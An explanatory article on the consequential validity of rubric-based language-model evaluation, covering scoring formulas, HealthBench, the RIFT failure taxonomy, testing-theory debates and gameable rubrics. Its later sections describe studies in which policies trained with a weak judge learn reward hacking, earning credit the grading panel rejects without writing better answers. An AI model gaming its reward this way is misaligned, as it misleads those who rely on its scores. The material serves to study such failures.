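# Consequential validity of rubric-based evaluation of language models

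## How a rubric turns judgments on single criteria into one score

Rubric-based evaluation scores the answers that language models write. An evaluator, usually a second language model called the judge, checks each answer against a rubric, which is a list of short statements about what a good answer to that task contains or avoids. Each statement, or criterion, is worth a number of points, called its weight. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that are true of the answer. AI developers use these scores to compare and train models, and researchers have begun to ask whether the scores stay useful once people rely on them in this way, a property they call consequential validity.

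*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where they turned an examiner's unspoken sense of quality into standards that someone else could apply. It sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into criteria that an answer either meets or does not. The rubrics described below are atomic.

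Grading a sum or a piece of code doesn't require a rubric with several criteria, because a program can compare the final number with the key or run the tests. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such a check is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. But a question about a patient's medicines has many acceptable answers, and an accurate answer can still leave out what the patient most needed to know. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, a taxonomy of how rubrics fail, name healthcare, law and finance as fields where a complete answer key is often unavailable. Experts could read every answer instead, but their time is expensive. Dixit and Hosseini (2026) explain in *Are We Grading Properly?* that with a rubric, physicians write the weighted criteria once and a model applies them to any number of answers.

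### A small example

Suppose someone taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether they can safely take ibuprofen too. The NHS lists ibuprofen among the medicines that may not mix well with lisinopril. Lisinopril's label, which DrugCentral reproduces, warns that painkillers of ibuprofen's class can weaken the drug's effect on blood pressure. In patients who are elderly, dehydrated or already have poor kidney function, the combination can also harm the kidneys, sometimes causing acute kidney failure. Patient.info's *Can I take Lisinopril and Ibuprofen together?* explains that ibuprofen blocks the chemicals that hold the kidney's blood vessels open, and recommends paracetamol as generally the safer choice. The average effect on blood pressure is modest. *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure* puts it at 3 mmHg of systolic pressure,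 relative to paracetamol, in patients on lisinopril's class of drugs or on calcium channel blockers.

An invented rubric for this question might have four criteria worth ten points in all.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: names the blood-pressure and kidney risk | 5 | met | not met |
| C2: advises asking a professional | 2 | not met | met |
| C3: offers an alternative | 2 | met | met |
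| C4: uses headings | 1 | not met | met |
| Rubric score | 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Answer A has two plain sentences, one on the risk and one on paracetamol, and scores 5 + 2 = 7 points out of 10. Answer B has tidy headings, suggests paracetamol and sends the reader to a pharmacist, but doesn't mention the risk of taking ibuprofen with lisinopril. It scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points. An answer that named only the risk would also score 5. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points from one criterion make up for points lost on another. Its own scheme gives an answer no credit unless it meets a minimum number of a case's 30 criteria.

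### The scoring formula, with penalties

Many rubrics also have criteria with negative weights, which take points away when an answer does something wrong. Write $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric scoring, give the score as

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)\right).$$

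The numerator is the points the answer earned minus the penalties it incurred. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights, which is the total a faultless answer would earn. The outer part of the formula keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a rubric has only penalties, the denominator would be zero, so *Autorubric* instead starts the answer at 1 and subtracts the share of the penalty weight that the answer triggers. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summarising clinical evidence, uses the same fraction with the same floor at zero.

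In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a clinical assistant and scored it with published rubrics. In one case, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the answer fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but met none of the other positive criteria, so it earned 7 points and lost 10. Its total was −3 out of 25, which the floor raises to 0. An answer that also left out fluids would total −10 and still score 0, because the formula does not distinguish between totals below zero.

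Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by phrasing each pitfall as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving it a positive weight. They then divide by the sum of all the weights. This phrasing changes the scores. They use weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.9 for a pitfall. On a rubric with one of each, a blank response avoids the pitfall and scores 0.9/2.6, or 0.35. If the pitfall were a penalty instead, and the total were divided by the positive weights alone, the blank response would score 0. An answer that meets both substantive criteria but commits the error scores 0.65 with the positive phrasing and 0.47 with the penalty.

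The score also depends on how finely the rubric's author divides the criteria. C1 above combines two requirements, blood pressure and kidneys, and an answer that names only one of them gets no points. If C1 were split into two criteria worth 2.5 points each, the same answer would get half the points. Dixit and Hosseini split each bundled criterion in a set of physician-written medical rubrics into equal parts and had the same judge regrade the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 percentage points. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered them by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the judge and the answering model, because an answer with one item from the list no longer got full marks. The original bundles aren't necessarily wrong, since a physician may well want all-or-nothing scoring, as Dixit and Hosseini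 acknowledge. But a score of 0.6 can't be interpreted without knowing how the rubric's author divided the task.

### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message that the model under test must answer. According to *ClinConsensus*, language models generated most of the conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the physicians' work took 11 months. *Dissecting HealthBench* puts the share of conversations in English at about 85%, and the rest are in some thirty other languages.

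HealthBench's weights run from −10 to +10. Each criterion is also labeled as concerning accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication or instruction following. Most criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. Most also seem to credit content that an answer should include, judging by the large share of them that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused to grade Google's AI summaries. The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation, so a single verdict counts for far more of the total than in HealthBench.

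### Comparing models and training them

To compare models, an evaluator averages each model's rubric scores over all the tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues report averages of 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.68 for their own product on the thousand hardest HealthBench conversations. The 0.46 means that GPT-5 earned a little under half of the available points on average. It is not the share of answers that were good enough to act on, which cannot be calculated from the total scores alone.

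The same score has a more demanding use in training. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. Gunjal and colleagues derived the reward from rubrics. They gathered roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions and had OpenAI models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each, using a reference answer. The policy, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

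The adjustment itself followed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. GRPO never asks whether a reward is high in absolute terms. It compares each of the $G$ attempts at one question with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the words of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, within limits that keep the policy from changing too much at once.

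Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the ibuprofen question. One resembles answer A (0.7), two resemble B (0.5), and one only uses headings and recommends a pharmacist (0.3). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The policy moves towards A, and training neither reinforces nor discourages the attempts like B. If a second attempt at 0.3 replaced the one like A, the mean would drop to 0.4, both attempts like B would have an advantage of +1, and training would reinforce an answer that leaves out the danger, because it scored highest in the group.

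The division can also enlarge small gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 would produce the same four advantages as the first group, although the attempts hardly differ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but skips the division, so small gaps remain small.

Rubric rewards did work in these experiments. The best policy trained with them beat a policy whose judge gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. It did better by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because HealthBench is itself a rubric test and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is cleaner evidence. In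 the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of using the formula above. Adding up weighted verdicts came second, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights potentially brittle, though easier to interpret.

In a further experiment, they trained policies on HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 held-out questions. Policies scored 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and saw only the question and the policy's answer, and 31.7% when it could also see a reference answer. With rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer, they scored 32.0%. Machine-written rubrics based on reference answers led to 35.9%, and the physicians' own rubrics to 34.8%. A rubric alone or a reference answer alone therefore added about 8 points to the lowest score, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12.

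### Reliability and content validity

Most checks of a rubric draw on two older ideas from testing theory. One is reliability, the extent to which repeated readings by one judge, or readings by different judges, give the same verdicts on the same answer. For HealthBench, physicians supplied 60,896 verdicts on the consensus criteria. GPT-4.1's agreement with them was 0.709 on macro-F1, a measure that gives the "met" and "not met" categories equal weight and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 from repeating the test on about a tenth of the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges from different companies apply 931 criteria to the reports of three AI research tools, and the judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts. Vague wording is one cause of disagreement. If an answer mentions the kidneys but not blood pressure, one judge may pass it on C1,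 which carries half of the rubric's points, and another may fail it.

Content validity is how well the criteria cover what the rubric's author wants to measure, and nothing else. The ibuprofen rubric awards a point for headings, which a two-sentence reply to a yes-or-no question has little need for, and it has no criterion about elderly or dehydrated patients, whom the drug's label specifically mentions. Replacing C4 with a one-point criterion on those patients would improve the coverage. Answer B would still score 0.4 without explaining why the two drugs interact badly, even though judges could all agree on how to grade it.

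## What "consequential validity" means, in testing and for rubrics

Answer B still scores 0.4, and how much that matters depends on how the score is used. One score that is too high among 5,000 hardly changes a benchmark average, but a policy trained using the same scoring as its reward can learn to write more answers like B. Educational testing specialists have argued for decades about whether such effects should count when judging the test itself. Rubric researchers borrowed the term "consequential validity" from that debate and gave it a narrower meaning.

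### Messick's account

Psychologists used to divide validity into three kinds: whether a test's questions covered the subject, whether its scores correlated with some outcome such as job performance, and whether the scores behaved as a theory of the trait predicted. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restates a view from his 1989 handbook chapter that merges the three into one judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the meaning people give a score and the actions they take because of it. On this view, only a reading or use of a test's scores can be valid, not the test itself.

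Messick distinguishes six aspects of this judgment. Five concern the construct, the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as reading ability. They cover whether the tasks represent the construct, whether people solve them by the mental processes the theory assumes, whether the scoring rule fits the construct's structure, whether scores keep their meaning across groups and settings, and whether scores correlate as expected with other measures. The sixth, the consequential aspect, covers the good and bad effects of interpreting and using scores, intended or not. If reformers promote a new kind of exam because they expect it to improve teaching, evidence that teaching improved is part of the case for the exam.

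Messick counts a test's bad effects against its validity only when they come from one of two sources of invalidity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out something important. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. For example, a knowledge test written in difficult prose gives poor readers marks that are too low, and a reading test built on a passage familiar to some pupils gives them marks that are too high. If a test accurately describes a real difference and someone suffers as a result, Messick treats the harm as a problem of social policy. He denies that "adverse social consequences of test use render the use invalid" on their own.

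He also warned against treating evidence about consequences as a separate type of validity called "consequential validity". The name stuck anyway.

### The dispute over consequences

Some specialists wanted to keep consequences out of the definition of validity. *A Misunderstood Grail* (Popham, 2008) defines validity as the accuracy of what someone infers about a test taker from a score. If a pupil answers 30 of 40 reading questions correctly, a teacher may infer that the pupil has mastered about 75% of the skills. That inference is right or wrong regardless of what the school does next. Popham agreed that educators should pay attention to a test's effects, but he thought it confusing to discuss them as part of validity.

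*On Consequential Validity* (Iliescu and Greiff, 2021) quotes a similar objection that Mehrens made in 1997. Mehrens thought it "unwise" to confound the quality of a patient's temperature reading with the doctor's choice of treatment. A presentation from NAGB, the board that oversees the main national test of American pupils, gives a harsher hypothetical example, in which a new test detects a cancer accurately and many people who receive a positive result kill themselves. The developer has a duty to look for such effects, but they do not change the test's accuracy.

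*Consequences Validity Evidence*, an article on educational assessment, argues the other side by comparing exams to mammograms. Mammograms are harder to interpret in younger women and often produce false positives, which lead to needless biopsies and distress. Most experts still agree that annual screening benefits women aged 50 to 74, because it greatly reduces the harm from breast cancer. The two examples are compatible, since one is about whether a result is true and the other is about whether it is worth having. They also fall on different sides of Messick's line, because much of the harm to younger women comes from mistaken results, while the deaths in the earlier cancer example follow from correct ones.

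Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, uses a court case to defend including use and consequences in validity. In 1972 a court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". The schools claimed that children who scored below 75 could not benefit from ordinary lessons. Shepard accepts that the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence elsewhere. But the schools also relied on it to decide which lessons would help which children, and it was not valid for that purpose.

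She also argues that testing experts taught courts, policymakers and parents to hear "valid" as a scientific assurance that a test suits its purpose. Keeping the word but quietly reducing its meaning to accurate measurement would, she says, be a "bait-and-switch". This is a good reason for experts to use the word carefully in public, but it doesn't show that accuracy and usefulness are one property. A critic like Mehrens could accept her argument and still report the two separately.

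The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, are closer to Shepard's view. Their 2014 edition ties validity to how well evidence and theory support "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests", and lists the consequences of testing among five sources of validity evidence. In a 1997 article quoted in NCME's *where my social justice warriors at* (2019), Shepard reported that some specialists worried that including consequences would overburden the concept of validity or overwork test makers. She later responded to this worry by proposing to state the claims that a particular use depends on and investigate the most critical ones first. In practice, few people investigated consequences. The 2019 piece counts only 16 studies of social consequences since the *Standards* changed their theory of validity in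 1999.

Iliescu and Greiff propose a wider definition of "the test" instead of settling the dispute. They imagine a consultant who sets up hiring tests that predict job performance well. A year later, the hiring decisions turn out much worse than predicted because managers ignored or misread the scores. If the test includes the report that managers read and the training they receive, its developer is responsible for those too. The wider definition is useful for spreading responsibility, but anyone repairing the hiring system still has to find out whether the questions or the report caused the bad decisions. The equivalent for a rubric would be to count the scoring formula and the training method as parts of the instrument, along with the list of criteria.

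### The narrower meaning in RIFT

Qi and colleagues cite Iliescu and Greiff as the source of the idea, but the RIFT taxonomy, which they released in April 2026, uses "consequential validity" for something more limited. In RIFT it means a rubric's downstream usefulness and its power to tell answers apart. Fairness to groups and effects on society, which occupied Messick and his critics, play no part. The category contains three failure modes:

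- **Hackable:** an answer could easily get a top score by inflating something superficial, such as its length or its number of citations, without becoming more correct or doing more of what the user asked. Such a rubric is gameable.
- **Low Signal:** the rubric as a whole would give nearly equal scores to answers of substantively different quality.
- **Redundant Criteria:** two or more criteria assess the same underlying requirement, so the rubric rewards or penalises one behaviour several times. This is double counting.

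The other five modes belong to reliability or content validity. A rubric may use vague words such as "appropriate" (Subjective), bundle several requirements into one criterion (Non-Atomic), or require the judge to check facts without supplying a reference (Ungrounded). It may also require the wrong thing or something needlessly narrow (Misaligned or Rigid), or leave out a task requirement (Missing Criteria).

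The list came from reading rubrics rather than from testing theory. Three experts read 85 rubrics over four rounds and produced 255 annotations. The rubrics came from five collections, two written by human experts and three by language models, and covered instruction following, coding, creative writing and long research reports. In the first round the experts wrote free-form criticisms, and GPT-5.2 drafted a list of failure modes from them. In later rounds the experts labeled new rubrics with the current list, noted what it missed, and revised it as a panel. They stopped when new rubrics revealed no new kinds of failure.

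The table shows how much the experts agreed on each mode and what share of rubrics had that mode. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Category | Failure mode | Kappa | Human-written | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | 0.59 | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Reliability | Non-Atomic | 0.54 | 26.3% | 60.0% |
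| Reliability | Ungrounded | 0.73 | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Content validity | Misaligned or Rigid | 0.57 | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Content validity | Missing Criteria | 0.69 | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | 0.74 | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Consequential validity | Low Signal | 0.86 | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Consequential validity | Redundant Criteria | 0.70 | 26.3% | 23.3% |

Agreement looks best on the consequential modes, and Low Signal has the highest kappa. (Qi and colleagues give a mean kappa of 0.64, although the eight values in the table average 0.68.) These figures probably come from a very small sample. The experts measured agreement in a final round, and the last of the four development rounds had ten rubrics. Pairs of experts agreed on Hackable 93.3% of the time on average. Ten rubrics would give both that percentage and a kappa of 0.74 if all three experts marked one rubric as hackable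 and one of them also marked a second. If this inference from the published numbers is right, the kappa for Hackable depends on two rubrics.

The prevalence figures also come from small samples. The percentages are all multiples of 1/19 for human-written rubrics and 1/30 for synthetic ones, which implies about 19 and 30 rubrics. If so, the experts found four gameable rubrics among the 30 synthetic ones and none among the 19 human-written ones. If four gameable rubrics were distributed at random among the 49, all four would be synthetic about 13% of the time. Low Signal would apply to 4 of the 19 human-written rubrics and 12 of the 30 synthetic ones, which is suggestive at most, and double counting was about equally common in both groups. Qi and colleagues conclude that human-written rubrics tend to be more consequentially valid, but the evidence for this is weak.

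They also recommend that experts review machine-written rubrics. All seven authors work for Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and evaluating AI, so the recommendation suits their employer's business.

How common these failures are remains unclear, even in larger samples. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models look for RIFT's failure modes in the 525 rubrics of HealthBench Professional. Depending on the model, the share of rubrics flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share flagged as low-signal from 12.4% to 89.7%. The same models agreed closely on whether an answer met a criterion, but much less on whether a set of criteria made a good rubric.

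### How sound criteria can add up to a poor score

An appendix to RIFT describes consequential failures as ones that can occur "even when individual criteria may be well-defined". Taken literally, this is easy to accept, because a clear criterion can still be irrelevant, like a point for headings in a two-sentence reply. A stronger and more interesting claim is that a rubric can fail even if every criterion is both clear and relevant. The argument for this stronger claim has four premises.

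1. A criterion is sound if judges agree on whether an answer meets it, and if meeting it makes an answer better, other things being equal.
2. A rubric score is a weighted sum of the verdicts on the criteria, so it also depends on which criteria are in the rubric, on their weights, and on which of them answers tend to meet together.
3. People use the score to prefer some answers to others, so it is useful only to the extent that better answers get higher scores.
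4. Some rubrics made entirely of sound criteria give a worse answer the same score as a better one, or a higher score.

It follows that checking every criterion separately cannot establish that the total is useful. Most of the burden falls on the fourth premise, and a simple model of quality shows why it holds. Suppose that the true quality of an answer $a$ is

$$q(a) = \sum_i \beta_i v_i(a) + u(a),$$

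where $v_i(a)$ is again the verdict on criterion $i$ (1 or 0), $\beta_i$ is how much meeting that criterion really improves an answer, and $u(a)$ stands for everything about the answer that no criterion mentions. Sound criteria have positive $\beta_i$. For two answers, let $\Delta$ mean the first answer's value minus the second's. With positive weights $w_i$ and no penalties, the differences in score and in quality are

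$$\Delta S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta v_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \Delta q = \sum_i \beta_i\,\Delta v_i + \Delta u.$$

Sound criteria don't guarantee that these two differences have the same sign. If the ibuprofen rubric gave a point for mentioning elderly or dehydrated patients instead of the one for headings, a physician could defend each of its four criteria.

Suppose an answer pastes in several pages of warnings from the drug's leaflet, followed by a line about paracetamol. It meets all four criteria and scores 1.0, although the reader may never find out whether to take the ibuprofen. Compared with Answer A, which scores 0.7 with two plain sentences, the long answer gains on $v$ but loses more on $u$, which is how a rubric becomes gameable. Now suppose two short answers also meet every criterion, but one gives a dangerously high dose of paracetamol. Both score 1.0 because $\Delta v_i$ is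 zero for every criterion, and the whole difference in quality is in $u$. A rubric that often gives equal scores to answers of different quality has low signal.

Double counting gives extra weight to the repeated quality. On the four-criterion rubric, an answer that names only the risk scores 5/10 and answer B scores 4/10. Suppose someone adds a fifth criterion, worth 2 points, for telling the reader to check with a pharmacist or doctor. This criterion is as clear and relevant as C2, but it repeats C2, which already covers advice to ask a professional. B sends the reader to a pharmacist, so it now earns 6 points out of 12, or 0.50, while the answer that names the risk earns 5 out of 12, or 0.42. The extra criterion puts B ahead even though B contains no more information about the danger than before.

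Nobody could discover the fault in the fifth criterion by reading it alone, because the fault is that it adds nothing once the second is there. This is true even if we call the fifth criterion unsound for that reason, which is a reasonable way to use the word. Similarly, Dixit and Hosseini call four of RIFT's modes criterion-scope, because the defect lies in a single criterion, and the other four rubric-scope, because an evaluator has to read the whole rubric to see the defect. The rubric-scope group contains the three consequential modes and Missing Criteria.

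The argument proves that such rubrics are possible, but not how often they occur or how much they matter. Dixit and Hosseini tested only one of RIFT's eight modes, bundling, for its effect on scores. They call the other seven "described, not shown to change scores". Splitting the bundles changed average scores by a few points but did not change the order of the six models they compared, so a defect that clearly affects scores may not affect a ranking.

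### Failures of consequences or failures of content

In each of the examples, the trouble began with the choice of criteria or weights, before anyone used the score, which makes "consequential" a doubtful name. Later in 2026, Aich and colleagues revised RIFT and placed gameability and redundancy under content validity. They also dropped Low Signal from the list of failure modes and added miscalibrated weighting, in which the points do not match the relative importance of the requirements. The revision isn't entirely consistent, because one appendix still has the heading "Consequential Validity Failures" above Hackable and Redundant Criteria, and an instruction for annotators to use the Low Signal label in certain cases.

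The move makes sense for double counting, because a reader can see the repetition in the rubric's text without grading any answers. In Messick's scheme, double counting would fall under the structural aspect, which concerns whether the way points combine fits what is being measured. Messick noticed a related gap in another researcher's case for a mathematics placement test. The case covered seven assumptions but did not address whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others, as it does in any simple total.

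Gameability also comes from the rubric's content. Pages of pasted warnings raise the score for reasons unrelated to quality, which is construct-irrelevant variance. The rubric also has no criterion for whether the reader can find the answer, which is construct underrepresentation. Under Messick's rule, any harm that follows would count against validity because it comes from these flaws. Validity also fails under Popham's narrower definition, which excludes consequences, because it is wrong to infer from a high score that the answer is good.

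A still narrower definition would count a gameable rubric as valid. According to Shepard, Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Scores on the ibuprofen rubric respond to quality, because naming the risk earns half the points, but they also respond to padding. Shepard objects to the definition because most people would dispute an intelligence test's validity if practice on similar questions raised scores.

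Still, the harm done by a flaw already in the rubric depends on how strongly someone tries to raise the score. While nobody writes answers with the rubric in mind, few of them will consist of pasted leaflets, and the scores may rank them well. Training on the same rubric can produce a different kind of answer, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Iliescu and Greiff describe a parallel in schools, where the mere existence of a test can lead teachers to teach to it instead of teaching the broader ability.

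Low discrimination is harder to treat as purely a problem of content. Sometimes the criteria are too generic, as when a rubric awards all its points for a helpful tone although the user asked for a database query. But a specific, well-chosen rubric can also stop separating answers. If every model's answer mentions the kidney risk and suggests paracetamol, those two criteria don't separate the models, although they may have separated the models of a year earlier. Whether a rubric discriminates depends on the answers, so it can't be determined by reading the criteria alone. By dropping Low Signal, the revision therefore removes the failure that fits least well under content validity.

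RIFT's experts assigned their labels by reading the rubrics, so the prevalence figures are predictions about how the rubrics will work in use. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that consequential validity may require measuring a rubric's downstream effects directly. They made one such comparison, using two of the synthetic collections, which record whether a judge's preference between two answers matched a human's. Rubrics had an average of 3.66 failure modes where judge and human disagreed, and 3.15 where they agreed. The correlation was 0.16, so the number of failure modes accounts for about 3% of the variation in agreement. The count combines all eight modes, so vague wording could explain as much of the link as gameability or double counting.

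## Gameable rubrics: high scores without better answers

In 2026, researchers ran several experiments to test directly what a gameable rubric does to a model trained on it, which counting failure modes can't show. To interpret the results, we need a definition that separates faults in the rubric from mistakes by the judge, because both can raise a score without improving the answer.

### What makes a rubric gameable

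Qi and colleagues had their experts ask whether someone could easily get full marks with an answer that is poor or doesn't do what the user asked. One warning sign is that most points go to quantity, such as a minimum number of tips or citations, with little check on relevance or repetition. Another is that an answer earns points for an assertion without evidence, such as calling a place "quiet". In their example of a gameable rubric, the user asks for a recommendation, but the rubric gives five points for at least ten advantages and five for at least ten disadvantages. An answer could list twenty trivial advantages and disadvantages and never recommend anything. Quantity requirements can be harmless if padding earns nothing. For example, a rubric with one point for each of five study tips passes if every tip must differ from the others and include a concrete example.

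The original ibuprofen rubric fails this test. A hypothetical answer tries to list every possible interaction, with a heading for each of thirty drugs, foods and supplements. One entry correctly names the risk to blood pressure and the kidneys, another suggests paracetamol, and the last line advises asking a pharmacist. The answer also falsely claims that milk cancels the effect of lisinopril and that ibuprofen turns lisinopril into a blood thinner. It scores 5 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 10 out of 10, while Answer A, with its two accurate sentences, still scores 7.

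The judge made no mistake here, since the long list really does meet all four criteria. Write $S(a)$ for the score that an answer $a$ would get if every verdict were correct, and $\hat S(a)$ for the score it gets from an actual judge. The difference in score between two answers then has two parts:

$$\Delta \hat S = \Delta S + \Delta(\hat S - S).$$

The second part is judge error. C1 requires an answer to mention both blood pressure and the kidneys, so if the judge credited an answer that mentioned only blood pressure, the five points would come from judge error. Gameability concerns the first part. A rubric is gameable if some easy change to an answer raises $S$ a lot, up to full marks, while the answer's true quality stays the same or falls.

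A hackable rubric is harder to distinguish from one with a missing criterion. The list gets full marks partly because no criterion penalises false claims, a kind of gap that RIFT labels separately as Missing Criteria. Taken literally, the experts' question about full marks would cover these gaps too, but they are so common that the Hackable label would then be useless. By the majority view of Dixit and Hosseini's five models, 89.1% of HealthBench Professional's rubrics lacked a criterion that the conversation called for. A more useful distinction is whether the gap gives anyone a reason to write a worse answer. Ignoring dehydrated patients doesn't change an answer's score on the ibuprofen rubric, whereas the false entries in the list come with padding that earns points.

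Low discrimination is a separate problem, because it concerns the answers models actually give. The ibuprofen rubric distinguishes answer A from answer B, scoring them 0.7 and 0.5, but it still gives its highest score to the list.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two parts separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a machine-generated collection. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge and another with a strong judge, keeping everything else the same.

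The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were giving credit that the panel did not. In science it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%.

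Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions, and the training judge and the panel graded the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked what fraction of the newly earned points the panel rejected. They call this fraction the exploitation rate:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in A_t \cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}.$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all the test questions, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the previous one. $B_t$ is the set that all three panel members reject at checkpoint $t$, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. For example, if the training judge newly credits an answer with C1 and C3 of the ibuprofen rubric, worth 5 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects C1, the rate is 5/7, or 71%. If one panel member accepts C1, the rate is zero. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion is deliberately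 cautious, but it does not protect against an error they all share.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel rejected most of the policy's newly earned points. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Model size made little difference. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

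The rate would rise even without the policy getting better at fooling the judge if the policy stopped improving, because correct new credits would become rarer while the judge kept making errors at the same pace. The reward curves are more convincing evidence that the policy is learning to fool the judge. In the weak-judge medical run, the training judge's reward rose until the end, while the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, whose rubrics weren't used in training, the same policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and had lost very little by the end.

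Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described each failure in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted them into three kinds:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%):** the criterion has several requirements and the answer meets only some. A judge that credits C1 for blood pressure alone makes this error.
- **Reading in what is absent (34.6%):** the answer never makes the required statement, but the judge infers it. An answer that says "be careful with ibuprofen" might get credit for naming the kidney risk.
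- **Loose matching (29.4%):** the judge accepts a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Credit for the kidney risk might go to an answer that mentions stomach bleeding, another side effect of ibuprofen.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies seem to have triggered more errors of the same kinds rather than discovering new kinds. In the largest subgroup, nearly a third of all cases, the criterion joined two requirements and the judge checked only one, although the grading instructions said to reject answers that met only one. Splitting such criteria might therefore prevent some judge errors, as well as changing how partial credit works.

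Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. The panel members' macro-F1 scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. The strong training judge matched the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak judge scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, there is therefore little reason to assume that the panel is right, and some of the 15% to 28% "exploitation" in the strong-judge runs may be panel error. These tests used different rubrics, and the answers came from GPT-4 models, so they also provide little evidence of how well the panel grades the unusual answers that a policy writes late in training.

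### When the judge is accurate and the answer is worse

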